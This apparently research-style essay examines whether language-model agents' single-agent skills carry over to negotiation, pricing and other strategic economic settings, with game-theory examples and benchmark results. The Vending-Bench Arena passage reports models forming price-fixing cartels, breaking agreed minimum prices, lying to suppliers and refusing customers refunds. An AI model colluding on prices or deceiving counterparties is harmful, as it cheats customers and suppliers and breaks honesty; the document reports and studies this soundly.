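# Language Models in Strategic Economic Settings: How Far Their Abilities Carry Over from Single-Agent Tasks

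## Language models as economic agents: background

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. On its own it produces only text. A language model agent connects such a model to other software, so that its output can start a web search, send a message or place an order, and the result returns to the model as new text. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent as the model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and repeats these steps until the task is over. By the textbook's definition, the combination is an agent because it acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next.

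An economic agent is an agent that makes choices with money or goods at stake, and its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Someone who tells an assistant to find a washing machine for under $600 is a principal, as is a retailer whose software negotiates with suppliers.

Many of the tasks language models do well involve no other party with its own interests. A compiler applies the same rules to a program no matter how desperate the programmer is, but a seller who notices that a buyer is desperate can raise the price.

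### What economic agents do now

Companies have used software to negotiate with suppliers for several years. Fox Business' early account, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, describes a chatbot from the Californian company Pactum that negotiated smaller contracts for equipment Walmart uses rather than resells. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported that by July 2026 Walmart was using Pactum's agents to negotiate payment terms and price discounts at scale. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone all use AI negotiators that make binding contracts. On September 8, 2026, Vertice (2026) launched Ana, an agent that negotiates software purchases. The company credits Ana with more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending, or roughly $125,000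 per negotiation.

The other party in these negotiations is usually a small supplier, with a person answering the messages. Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* describes a system that can run 2,000 negotiations at once, around the clock, while giving each supplier time to prepare a bid and make a counteroffer. The supplier can also refuse, or accept a lower price in exchange for faster payment. A supplier who learns that the software always concedes on the third message has good reason to hold out until then the next year.

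Firms mostly say they hand this work to software because they are short of staff. A June 2026 interview promoting Pactum included the claim that companies never negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because nobody has the time (Procurement Magazine, 2026). Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, made the same case in an October 2026 podcast covered by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. He argued that big companies ignored purchases below $50,000 before agents, so even an imperfect negotiator carries almost no risk, because the company would otherwise have paid the bill. This is persuasive only if the agent cannot agree to anything worse than the bill. A clever supplier might talk it into a longer contract or an extra service, and the size of that risk depends on how well the agent handles people who are trying to outwit it. Lio's customers seem to have considered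 this risk. At first a person approves the agent's proposal in every round, and as customers come to trust the agent, they raise the limit on what it may negotiate alone from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of thousands.

Shopping is the newer and more visible use. Meta introduced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) found it to be the busiest agent it tracked over the following Black Friday weekend. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts only purchases that an agent itself completed, not those by shoppers who clicked through from a chatbot. Such orders on its network were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and Muse placed 53% of them in the week to November 29. However, the base was tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded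 $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

Retailers react to shopping agents, though more slowly than a haggler would. Some stores' security rules block automated browsers, and Forter warns that these rules turn away agents acting for genuine customers. Advertising is also changing because software is less susceptible to ads aimed at people, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) explains. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, describes retailers competing to be visible in agents' automated searches and deal comparisons.

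In pricing, the agent acts for the seller, and customers and rival sellers react to what it does. Customers also remember what they paid in the past. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on people who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw the deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. Xie's own paper is a theoretical model of what happens when the customer also has an agent. Each agent works within limits set by its principal, such as a cap on discounts or spending, and forms its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer. Suppose both principals want to split the gains from a sale evenly, and the product costs the seller $40. The seller's agent estimates the buyer's value at $100 and asks for $70. The buyer's agent estimates it at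 $80 and will pay no more than $60. They make no deal even though they apply the same fairness rule and, if the buyer's agent is right, any price between $40 and $80 would have left both sides better off.

The clearest illustration of bidding is a hypothetical in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), in which two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. Each assistant can raise its bid, or give way and accept compensation that it then spends on another request its user cares about more. Each assistant's best offer depends on what the other will do.

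### A passive environment, other people, other agents

Some of this work takes place in a passive environment, where nothing on the other side chooses in response to the agent. Buying a television at a listed price is close to that. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes how, in autumn 2026, Visa had 22 personal agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, then checked whether what they bought or suggested suited the shopper. This is a single-agent task because the outcome depends on the agent's actions and on surroundings that do not respond to them. The label holds only over short periods, since a store's page is passive for the few minutes a purchase takes but the retailer rewrites it over a season.

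When Walmart's software bargains with a furniture supplier, the other party is a person who has costs to cover and may resent how the last round went. Most documented deployments of negotiating software also have a person on the other side.

AI agents still rarely deal with one another outside experiments. ChatGPT and Google's agent can buy through a checkout protocol, a standard connection by which a store opens its checkout to an agent, but this checkout only totals the basket and takes payment, without negotiating. Forter found that only 20% of agent orders in the week of November 23 used such a protocol. In the other 80%, the agent clicked through the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would. On December 4, 2026, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, still placed in the "near future" a scenario in which a buyer's assistant talks to the sales agents of three car dealerships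 about a sedan under $35,000. Anthropic has run a trial called Project Deal in which agents traded goods on behalf of real people. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic was also consulting law firms in October 2026 about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before sending its own agents into such negotiations.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give the fullest argument for expecting AI agents to transact with one another more. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents do this, and they classify such economies by origin and permeability. An economy may be designed on purpose or emerge as many people adopt agents, and it is more permeable the more events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect the default outcome to be emergent and highly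 permeable. Their argument is roughly that personal assistants will spread, and common standards such as Agent2Agent will let assistants from different companies exchange messages. When two users want the same scarce thing, their assistants will have to settle who gets it. Software can bargain far faster than people can, and a more capable assistant tends to get its user a better deal, so each user has reason to want a faster and stronger one. Tomašev and colleagues call the result high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading on stock exchanges, and they cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, which most accounts blame on interacting trading programs.

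This argument is based on incentives and includes no dates. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from studying online platforms, arguing that a consumer's agent, unlike a search page, can express what the consumer wants in a form that a seller's agent can answer directly. Some firms are building for this, including Walmart, which describes its aim as a "multi-agent ecosystem". The boldest forecast, from the research firm Gartner and cited in Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement*, is that $15 trillion of business purchases will pass through AI agents by 2028. Activant is an investor making a case for this market, and Stripe's holiday figures are a reason to be suspicious of any date. A shift to agents dealing with agents seems easier to believe than the predicted speed. Once a large buyer uses software to negotiate with thousands of small suppliers, the suppliers face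 the same staff shortage the buyer did and can buy the same kind of software.

### How to read a game

Game theorists study **strategic settings** like these, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor must each choose a side to pass on. A *game* is a simplified description of such a setting that specifies who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and how much each gains or loses from every combination of choices. That gain or loss is the player's **payoff**. Someone who would have paid up to $200 for a used bicycle and gets it for $150 has a payoff of $50.

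The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. The same structure arises in trade, for example when two cafés on one street each choose whether to keep their coffee price or undercut the other. The numbers are daily profits in hundreds of dollars, with Café A's first and Café B's second.

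| | Café B keeps its price | Café B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Café A keeps its price** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Café A undercuts** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

We can read the table by fixing one café's choice and comparing the other's options. If B keeps its price, A earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by undercutting. If B undercuts, A earns 2 by keeping its price and 4 by undercutting. A does better by undercutting in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B.

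A **best response** is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If a friend is waiting at the north entrance of the station, the best response is to go there too. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. For example, everybody driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium. For two players with payoffs u_A and u_B, the pair of strategies (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium when u_A(a, b) ≥ u_A(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and u_B(a, b) ≥ u_B(a, b′) for every alternative b′. In the café game, the only cell that meets this condition is the one where both owners undercut and earn 4 each. Both would prefer the cell where they each earn 6, but from there either could earn 8 by undercutting. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but not necessarily an outcome the players like. A game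 can also have several equilibria, since everybody driving on the left is one too.

In a **zero-sum game**, such as poker between friends, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Most economic dealings are **mixed-motive games**, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, if a buyer values a desk at $500 and it costs the seller $300, a deal creates a *surplus* of $200. Both can gain from the deal, but each wants a larger share of the surplus. An agent that treats the sale as zero-sum may bargain so hard that no deal is made and both sides lose that gain.

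Haggling is harder because of **imperfect information**, meaning that some relevant facts are hidden from a player. A person buying a used car does not know the lowest price the seller would take. An offer therefore reveals something about whoever makes it, as well as proposing a deal. Textbooks often use a separate term, incomplete information, for hidden costs and values, but John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to analyse them with the same tools.

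**Repeated play** means that the same parties meet again, which can change the answer. A butcher who sees the same customer every Saturday has a reason not to sell that customer bad meat. Suppose that the two café owners have a probability d of competing again after each day, and that each keeps the price until the other undercuts, then undercuts for ever. Keeping the price earns 6 a day, for an expected total of 6/(1 − d). Undercutting earns 8 once and 4 a day from then on, for an expected total of 8 + 4d/(1 − d). Keeping the price earns at least as much whenever d is one half or more, so two self-interested owners can sustain the high price if they are likely enough to meet again. Customers then pay that higher price, which is why competition authorities are interested in price competition between language models.

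**Self-play** is play between copies of the same model, for testing or training. It takes few resources and provides an opponent of equal strength, but that opponent has the same blind spots as the player.

### The question

A **world model** is an internal or written model that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. A driver uses one to predict that the car will slide if it brakes on ice. Formally, it is a function T that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that prices and sales, unlike the motion of a planet, depend on the decisions of people and firms who form and revise expectations. The next state of an economic world therefore depends on their choices as well as the agent's action. The agent also needs an **opponent model**, a prediction of how another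 party, whether a rival or a partner, will act. That party may also be making predictions about the agent.

Language models have become very good at tasks in which no other party makes choices. **Strategic generalisation** is the further ability to play well in games, or against parties, that differ from those met in training, as when a strong bridge player does well against strangers at a card game new to everyone at the table. A firm that picks its negotiating agent by its scores in mathematics and programming assumes that skill at single-agent tasks carries over to settings where others also make choices, but it may not.

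Researchers have studied this question in several ways. The most direct is to compare how the same models perform a task alone and in a group. Textbook games like the prisoner's dilemma are easy to score because they have known solutions, but they are covered extensively in the models' training data, so the models may be recalling those solutions. Using newly generated games and unfamiliar partners guards against this. Training experiments, which teach a model one kind of problem and test it on another, come closest to showing cause and effect. Simulated markets add prices, messages and private costs while the experimenter still knows every participant's true values. These simulations can be very large. An MIT-led competition ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries, according to PYMNTS. Trials with real goods and customers are the closest to deployment,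 but they are few, and most can't be repeated under the same conditions with a different agent to see what would have changed.

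## Theory: what a world model leaves undecided when others also choose

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without storing any predictions. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks in a fixed environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment. This is a good theoretical reason to expect skill at some single-agent tasks to carry over to others. However, the proof assumes that the environment always behaves in the same way, so it does not cover settings where rivals change their behaviour.

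### What a general agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues begin with an environment that has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and makes no random choices. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve each of these goals.

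Let P be the true probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth for goals of 11 steps, and within 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

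The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up a box on 70% of its attempts, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone.

1. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It must make 100 grabs, and it succeeds either if at most r of them pick up a box or if more than r do. Its first action commits it to one alternative.
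2. The number of successful grabs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The robot can't influence this number, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.
3. The observer repeats the question with r rising from 0 to 100. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" at first and switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 70.
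4. The observer divides 70 by 100 and has the probability.

A robot with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late because the two alternatives are almost equally good near the median, which is why the bound includes δ. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole table of probabilities, which is the world model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step are an exception. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely. They tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

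Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the true state. With random choices allowed, the result holds only for failure rates below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives picks the better one half the time and reveals nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't see the true state, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that can't tell where it is will still eventually make all 100 grabs by wandering at random, so it only needs to know which alternative to choose at the start.

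This makes the extension weaker than its title suggests. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without ever knowing it, because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the probabilities. Penalising slowness might also make the result false. Few principals would give a purchasing agent unlimited time or judge it by facts nobody can observe.

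### Where the theorem stops

Both results require the probabilities to stay the same over time, and in a market a rival's decisions are part of those probabilities. Suppose the agent takes action a while a rival takes action b with probability π(b | s). The probability of reaching s′ is then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T describes the market itself. If the rival follows one rule for ever, such as always charging $60, then π is constant and the rival is effectively part of the environment. The theorem applies, and a general agent must have learned P. But P combines the market with this particular rival. When the rival changes its rule, P changes even though T has not, and the theorem no longer gives any assurance about the agent's performance.

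A new rival is therefore like a new environment, so strategic generalisation requires coping with new environments. Richens and colleagues argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Markets also break the theorem's requirement that every state be reachable from every other, since a firm can't undo a bankruptcy. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

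### A price cut that goes wrong

The following example shows how much money can depend on predicting a rival when there is nothing left to learn about the market. Two online shops, A and B, sell similar lamps, and each lamp costs them $20. Every week A sells

q_A = 100 − 2p_A + p_B

lamps, where p_A and p_B are the two prices. Each dollar A adds to its price loses it two sales, and each dollar B adds sends one sale to A. B's demand has the same form with the prices swapped, and both shops know these formulas exactly.

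A's weekly profit is (p_A − 20)(100 − 2p_A + p_B). Its derivative with respect to p_A is 140 + p_B − 4p_A, and setting this to zero gives A's best response, p_A = 35 + p_B/4. Both shops charge $60 at the start, so A calculates that its best response is 35 + 60/4 = $50.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60 | $60 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| What A expects after its cut | $50 | $60 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
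| After B's best response | $50 | $47.50 | $1,425 | $1,512.50 |
| Nash equilibrium | $46.67 | $46.67 | $1,422 | $1,422 |

A expects to earn an extra $200 a week by cutting its price to $50. But B can also find its best response, which to a price of $50 is 35 + 50/4 = $47.50. Once B charges that, A earns $175 a week less than it did before the cut. If the shops keep responding to each other, their prices approach the point where p = 35 + p/4, which is about $46.67, and each shop earns about $1,422 a week.

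A had a perfect world model and could predict exactly how many lamps it would sell at any pair of prices. Its mistake was to predict that B would keep its price at $60.

A's best price depends on how B behaves. If B never reacts, A should charge $50 and earn $1,800. If B sees A's price and always answers with its own best response, A should charge $48.57 and earn about $1,429. If B keeps its price at $60 until A undercuts it and then charges $46.67 forever, A should stay at $60, as long as the chance of competing again each week is at least about 53%. An agent that knew everything else about the lamp market, but not how B behaves, would have no way to choose between these prices.

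### Three difficulties in predicting a rival

**Estimates from past data can fail when rivals adapt.** Suppose A doesn't know the demand formula and estimates it from a year in which A tried many prices while B stayed at $60. The records fit q_A = 160 − 2p_A perfectly. If B had instead answered every price with its best response, the same customers would have produced records that fit q_A = 135 − 1.75p_A perfectly. Either formula will fail once B changes its behaviour.

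Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, call this problem "policy-physics entanglement". A learner that doesn't observe its opponent's actions can't separate the rules of the world from the opponent's habits, so its model describes how the world works against that one opponent. They demonstrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every win or loss involving paper counts double. A model that saw both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly, but one that saw only one player's moves became less accurate during training than it was at random initialization. They also warn that a strong opponent can deliberately choose actions that make the learner's model less accurate.

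The shops could avoid this mistake by recording both prices. In a negotiation, this would only partly help, because the other side's lowest acceptable price stays hidden. Even a complete record goes out of date if the rival is learning too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this "policy drift". Everyone keeps updating their strategy, so the data don't come from any one stable pattern of play.

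Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply a similar criticism to the training of language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of the model's attempts earned a reward. This works well in mathematics and programming, where methods that worked before will keep working. When the model faces opponents who are also learning, however, this training prepares it for how they behaved in the past.

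**Several equilibria may exist.** The two best-response lines in the lamp market cross only once, so a single week's competition has one equilibrium, but bargaining usually has many. Suppose that in the desk sale described earlier, which has a surplus of $200, each side privately names the share it wants. They trade if the two demands fit within $200, and otherwise both get nothing. A split of $100 and $100 is an equilibrium, but so is $150 and $50, because neither side can gain by changing its demand alone. If the buyer expects an even split while the seller expects to get $150, they lose the sale. Each has made a best response to a reasonable prediction, and they could not have worked out from the rules which prediction to make. People solve this problem with customs, such as splitting the difference, which an agent has to learn from the people or agents who follow them.

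Replacing one member can badly hurt a trained team, as Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) show in *MetaMind*. They trained small neural networks, not language models, to fight as teams in the video game StarCraft. They then replaced one member of each team with an agent from a separate training run, leaving the game unchanged. The comparison system, MARIE, had won more than 70% of its battles on 12 of 13 maps with its own team-mates. After replacements on eight maps, its median win rate averaged 25.9%. The new agents had learned the game as well as the ones they replaced, but had learned different ways of working together.

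**Each party's prediction depends on what it thinks the other predicts.** A shop that expects its rival to stay at $60 charges $50. If it expects the rival to reason the same way and charge $50, it charges $47.50, and with one more round of reasoning it charges about $46.88. Each change is a quarter of the previous one, so the price settles quickly and a shop that stops after three or four rounds loses very little. In rock-paper-scissors, the reasoning never settles. Someone who expects rock plays paper, someone who expects paper plays scissors, and someone who expects scissors plays rock again. An equilibrium ends the cycle because nobody wants to change strategy even after predicting the others correctly. But a player still has to guess whether the other side will play its equilibrium strategy.

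### When the rules are enough

Players of zero-sum games can ignore most of these difficulties and still be safe. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, v (the minimax theorem). The first player has a strategy that wins at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has one that keeps the first from winning more than v on average.

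An equilibrium strategy gives its player this guarantee. Let u(x, y) be the amount the first player wins, and the second loses, when they use strategies x and y. Let (x*, y*) be an equilibrium, with u(x*, y*) = v. Since y* is the second player's best response to x*, no other strategy reduces the first player's winnings further, so u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y, including strategies the first player has not anticipated.

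In the double-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors for 1 point, while paper beats rock and scissors beats paper for 2 points each. The equilibrium, which anyone can calculate from the rules alone, is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 40%. Against rock, this mixture wins 2 points a fifth of the time and loses 1 point two fifths of the time, for an average of zero. It also averages zero against paper and scissors, so no opponent can expect to beat it.

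Safe play can forgo large gains, though, and exploiting a weak opponent requires a model of that opponent, even in a zero-sum game. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the mixture still averages zero, while a player who has noticed the habit can win 2 points every round by playing paper.

Correct rules and enough computation are sufficient if the only goal is safety. This makes code world models a natural fit for zero-sum games. In a code world model, a language model writes a game's rules as a program, which a search algorithm then uses to plan. The computation may still be difficult. As Holeček and Lisý point out, learning methods designed for single-agent problems tend to cycle in zero-sum games, so reaching an equilibrium requires specialized methods.

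The guarantee fails in mixed-motive games because the rival's best response is no longer the one that hurts the player most. In the lamp market, A earns about $1,422 in equilibrium, but charging the equilibrium price of $46.67 does not guarantee that amount. If B gave its lamps away, A's profit would fall to about $178. A can guarantee itself at most $450, by charging $35. But B would lose $20 on every lamp it gave away, so it has no reason to do this. If A still charged $35 to protect itself against free lamps, and B made its best response of $43.75, A would earn about $1,106, which is $316 less than in equilibrium.

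Playing safe works even worse in bargaining. The other side can always refuse, so a buyer can guarantee itself only zero, which it would also get by walking away. Combining strategies from different equilibria can also fail in bargaining, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the combined strategies still form an equilibrium with the same value. When the desk's buyer demands 100 and its seller demands 150, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but they make no deal.

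Meulemans and colleagues note that the most impressive results in multi-agent learning come from purely competitive games or purely cooperative tasks, and they call robust learning in mixed-motive settings an unsolved challenge. A program's superhuman poker play against one opponent is thus weak evidence about how it would negotiate a supply contract.

### Are other agents just part of the world?

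One could reply that shop B is as much a part of A's world as the customers are. The customers make choices too, and a simple demand formula describes those choices well enough. Perhaps a rich enough world model would describe B in the same way, and "opponent model" is only a name for one part of it.

The reply is mathematically correct. Meulemans and colleagues show how to combine a shared environment with everyone else's policies (the rules by which they act) into a "personal environment" for one agent. This predicts what the agent will observe after each of its actions, given everything that has happened so far. It can include rivals who learn, because their learning also depends on what has happened. An agent could assign a probability to each personal environment on a list of possible ones, then update those probabilities as evidence arrives. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that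 the agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true environment has a nonzero probability from the start, even when the future doesn't resemble the past.

The condition that the truth must be on the list, called a "grain of truth", is very hard to satisfy when each agent is trying to predict the other. Suppose A lists every policy it thinks B might follow, and B does the same for A. A then works out its best policy, which may not be on B's list. B could add it, but that changes B's predictions and therefore B's best policy, which may now be missing from A's list. If A adds that policy, the same problem arises again. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this loop with an idealised predictor that can make consistent predictions about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

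The paper acknowledges that no computer could run these ideal agents and that they must all consult the same predictor, so part of their agreement exists before they meet. Agents from competing companies share no such predictor. The proof shows that mutual prediction is a coherent idea, which was in some doubt, but it gives no reason to think that a language model trained on text and programming problems has learned to do it.

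In their theory, an agent predicts its own actions along with everyone else's, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy of itself will do. If A and B run the same model in the same situation, A may reason that B will pick whatever price A picks. The profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at $60, so both shops keep the high price without communicating. Under standard game theory, this reasoning is wrong because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A should charge $46.67. Philosophers have argued for decades about which side is right. The difference for customers is more than $13 a lamp, and it could matter in practice if many shops buy their pricing agents from the same developer.

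A second problem with the reply is that "world model" can mean several things. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. An environment model predicts what an agent will observe after any actions it might take. An agent model predicts what the agent will do after any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts only the sequence of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together.

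A model that predicts the result of every possible series of actions can need far more internal states than a joint model of what the agent and environment actually do. In one example, an environment has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1, and an agent can reset it at random or hold it fixed while taking noisy readings. Predicting the result of every possible series of holds requires infinitely many internal states, because evidence about the hidden state can keep building up. But the agent never holds more than twice in a row, so a joint model needs only five states.

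Baltieri and colleagues leave the case of several agents for later work, but the point carries over. If both lamp shops have charged $60 every week for a year, a model that predicts "$60, $60, 40 lamps each" has been right every week, but it doesn't help a shop decide whether to cut its price. The convergence theorem of Blackwell and Dubins has the same gap, since it concerns predictions of what will happen given how the agent behaves, and a shop that never cuts its price never learns how its rival would react. A world model that includes other agents can therefore predict the established pattern perfectly and still omit how they would respond to a change, which a strategic decision depends on.

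Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should model others as "intentional entities" with goals and beliefs, separately from the background. Their system, MetaMind, first learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, and checks each inference by testing whether those goals and beliefs would have produced the same actions. It then applies the same procedure to others. In the StarCraft test with replaced team-mates, its median win rate averaged 62.7%, compared with MARIE's 25.9%. Some of this gap may instead come from a special procedure MetaMind had for adjusting to newcomers from a small amount of play.

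A separate opponent model isn't always worth having. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained agents to compete for food on a small grid where they could see only nearby squares. Some agents had a component that predicted where the opponent was heading. Against a new opponent that was also looking for food, these agents kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 goals over agents without the component. In well-trained cases, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that chased the learner, since there was no hidden destination to predict. It also disappeared on a map with plentiful food. Any benefit the component brought there remained when the researchers switched off its predictions after training, so it had mainly made training more stable.

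The strongest reason to keep the two models separate is that rivals change more often than markets do. If a shop knows q_A = 100 − 2p_A + p_B and estimates B's pricing rule separately, it can keep the formula when a new competitor replaces B and relearn only the pricing rule. A shop that knows only q_A = 160 − 2p_A has to start over, and may not notice this until its first price cut goes wrong.

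## The same models tested alone and in groups

If predicting other parties' behavior is a separate skill, how well a model does alone should not fully predict how well it does in a group.

### One vending machine, then several on the same street

The AI safety company Andon Labs runs a simulated vending-machine business in two versions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model manages the business for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives more detailed rules. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Sales depend on the day, the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal,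 and the model cannot reverse a payment. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model sees only the most recent ones, so it has to keep notes. The score depends only on the balance at the end of the year.

This is not a pure single-agent task, because the suppliers respond to what the model writes. What it lacks is a competitor.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors to Vending-Bench. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

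This is the café game with email, except that it ends after a simulated year. On the last day, nobody loses anything by undercutting. If all the players expect that, they have no reason to hold the price on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Models do not always reason this way. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still performed below expectations.

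Lying doesn't guarantee a win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds, yet lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. Its source is Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo version, and that the models knew they were in a simulation. Their conduct is therefore weaker evidence of how they would treat real customers.

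The Arena is useful for seeing how models affect one another, but it is a poor measure of how much of their solo ability carries over. A model's Arena balance can differ from its solo balance for reasons other than skill. Rivals on the same street take customers from even a perfect manager, while a price agreement can raise everyone's balance. Changing one competitor can change the winner's earnings even if the winner's skill stays the same. First place among three models is also weaker evidence of ability than a high place on a long leaderboard.

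### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran a cleaner test by removing the conflict of interest. They built a simulated office in which nobody loses by helping. Ten copies of one model play for twenty rounds. The office has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own share. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. It keeps a copy of anything it sends. The researchers told all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue, although each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits.

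The best policy is simply to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit immediately. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, or 79% of that. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Yadav and colleagues measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across eight models, the correlation between these scores and the group's output was only 0.16.

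That correlation comes from only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or fairly strongly negative. Chatbot Arena votes also measure which answers people like, which may have little to do with passing budget figures to a colleague. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is stronger evidence. It is a single counterexample, but it is enough to refute the assumption that the stronger of two models must do better in a group.

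### Unwilling or unable?

A group can fail because its members won't help or because they can't do the work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requests every missing piece for the agents, so they can't fail by asking for too little. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, so an agent only has to ask and submit. The second version is almost a single-agent task, because no agent's decision can stop another from finishing a task.

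The figures are percentages of what the perfect policy achieves.

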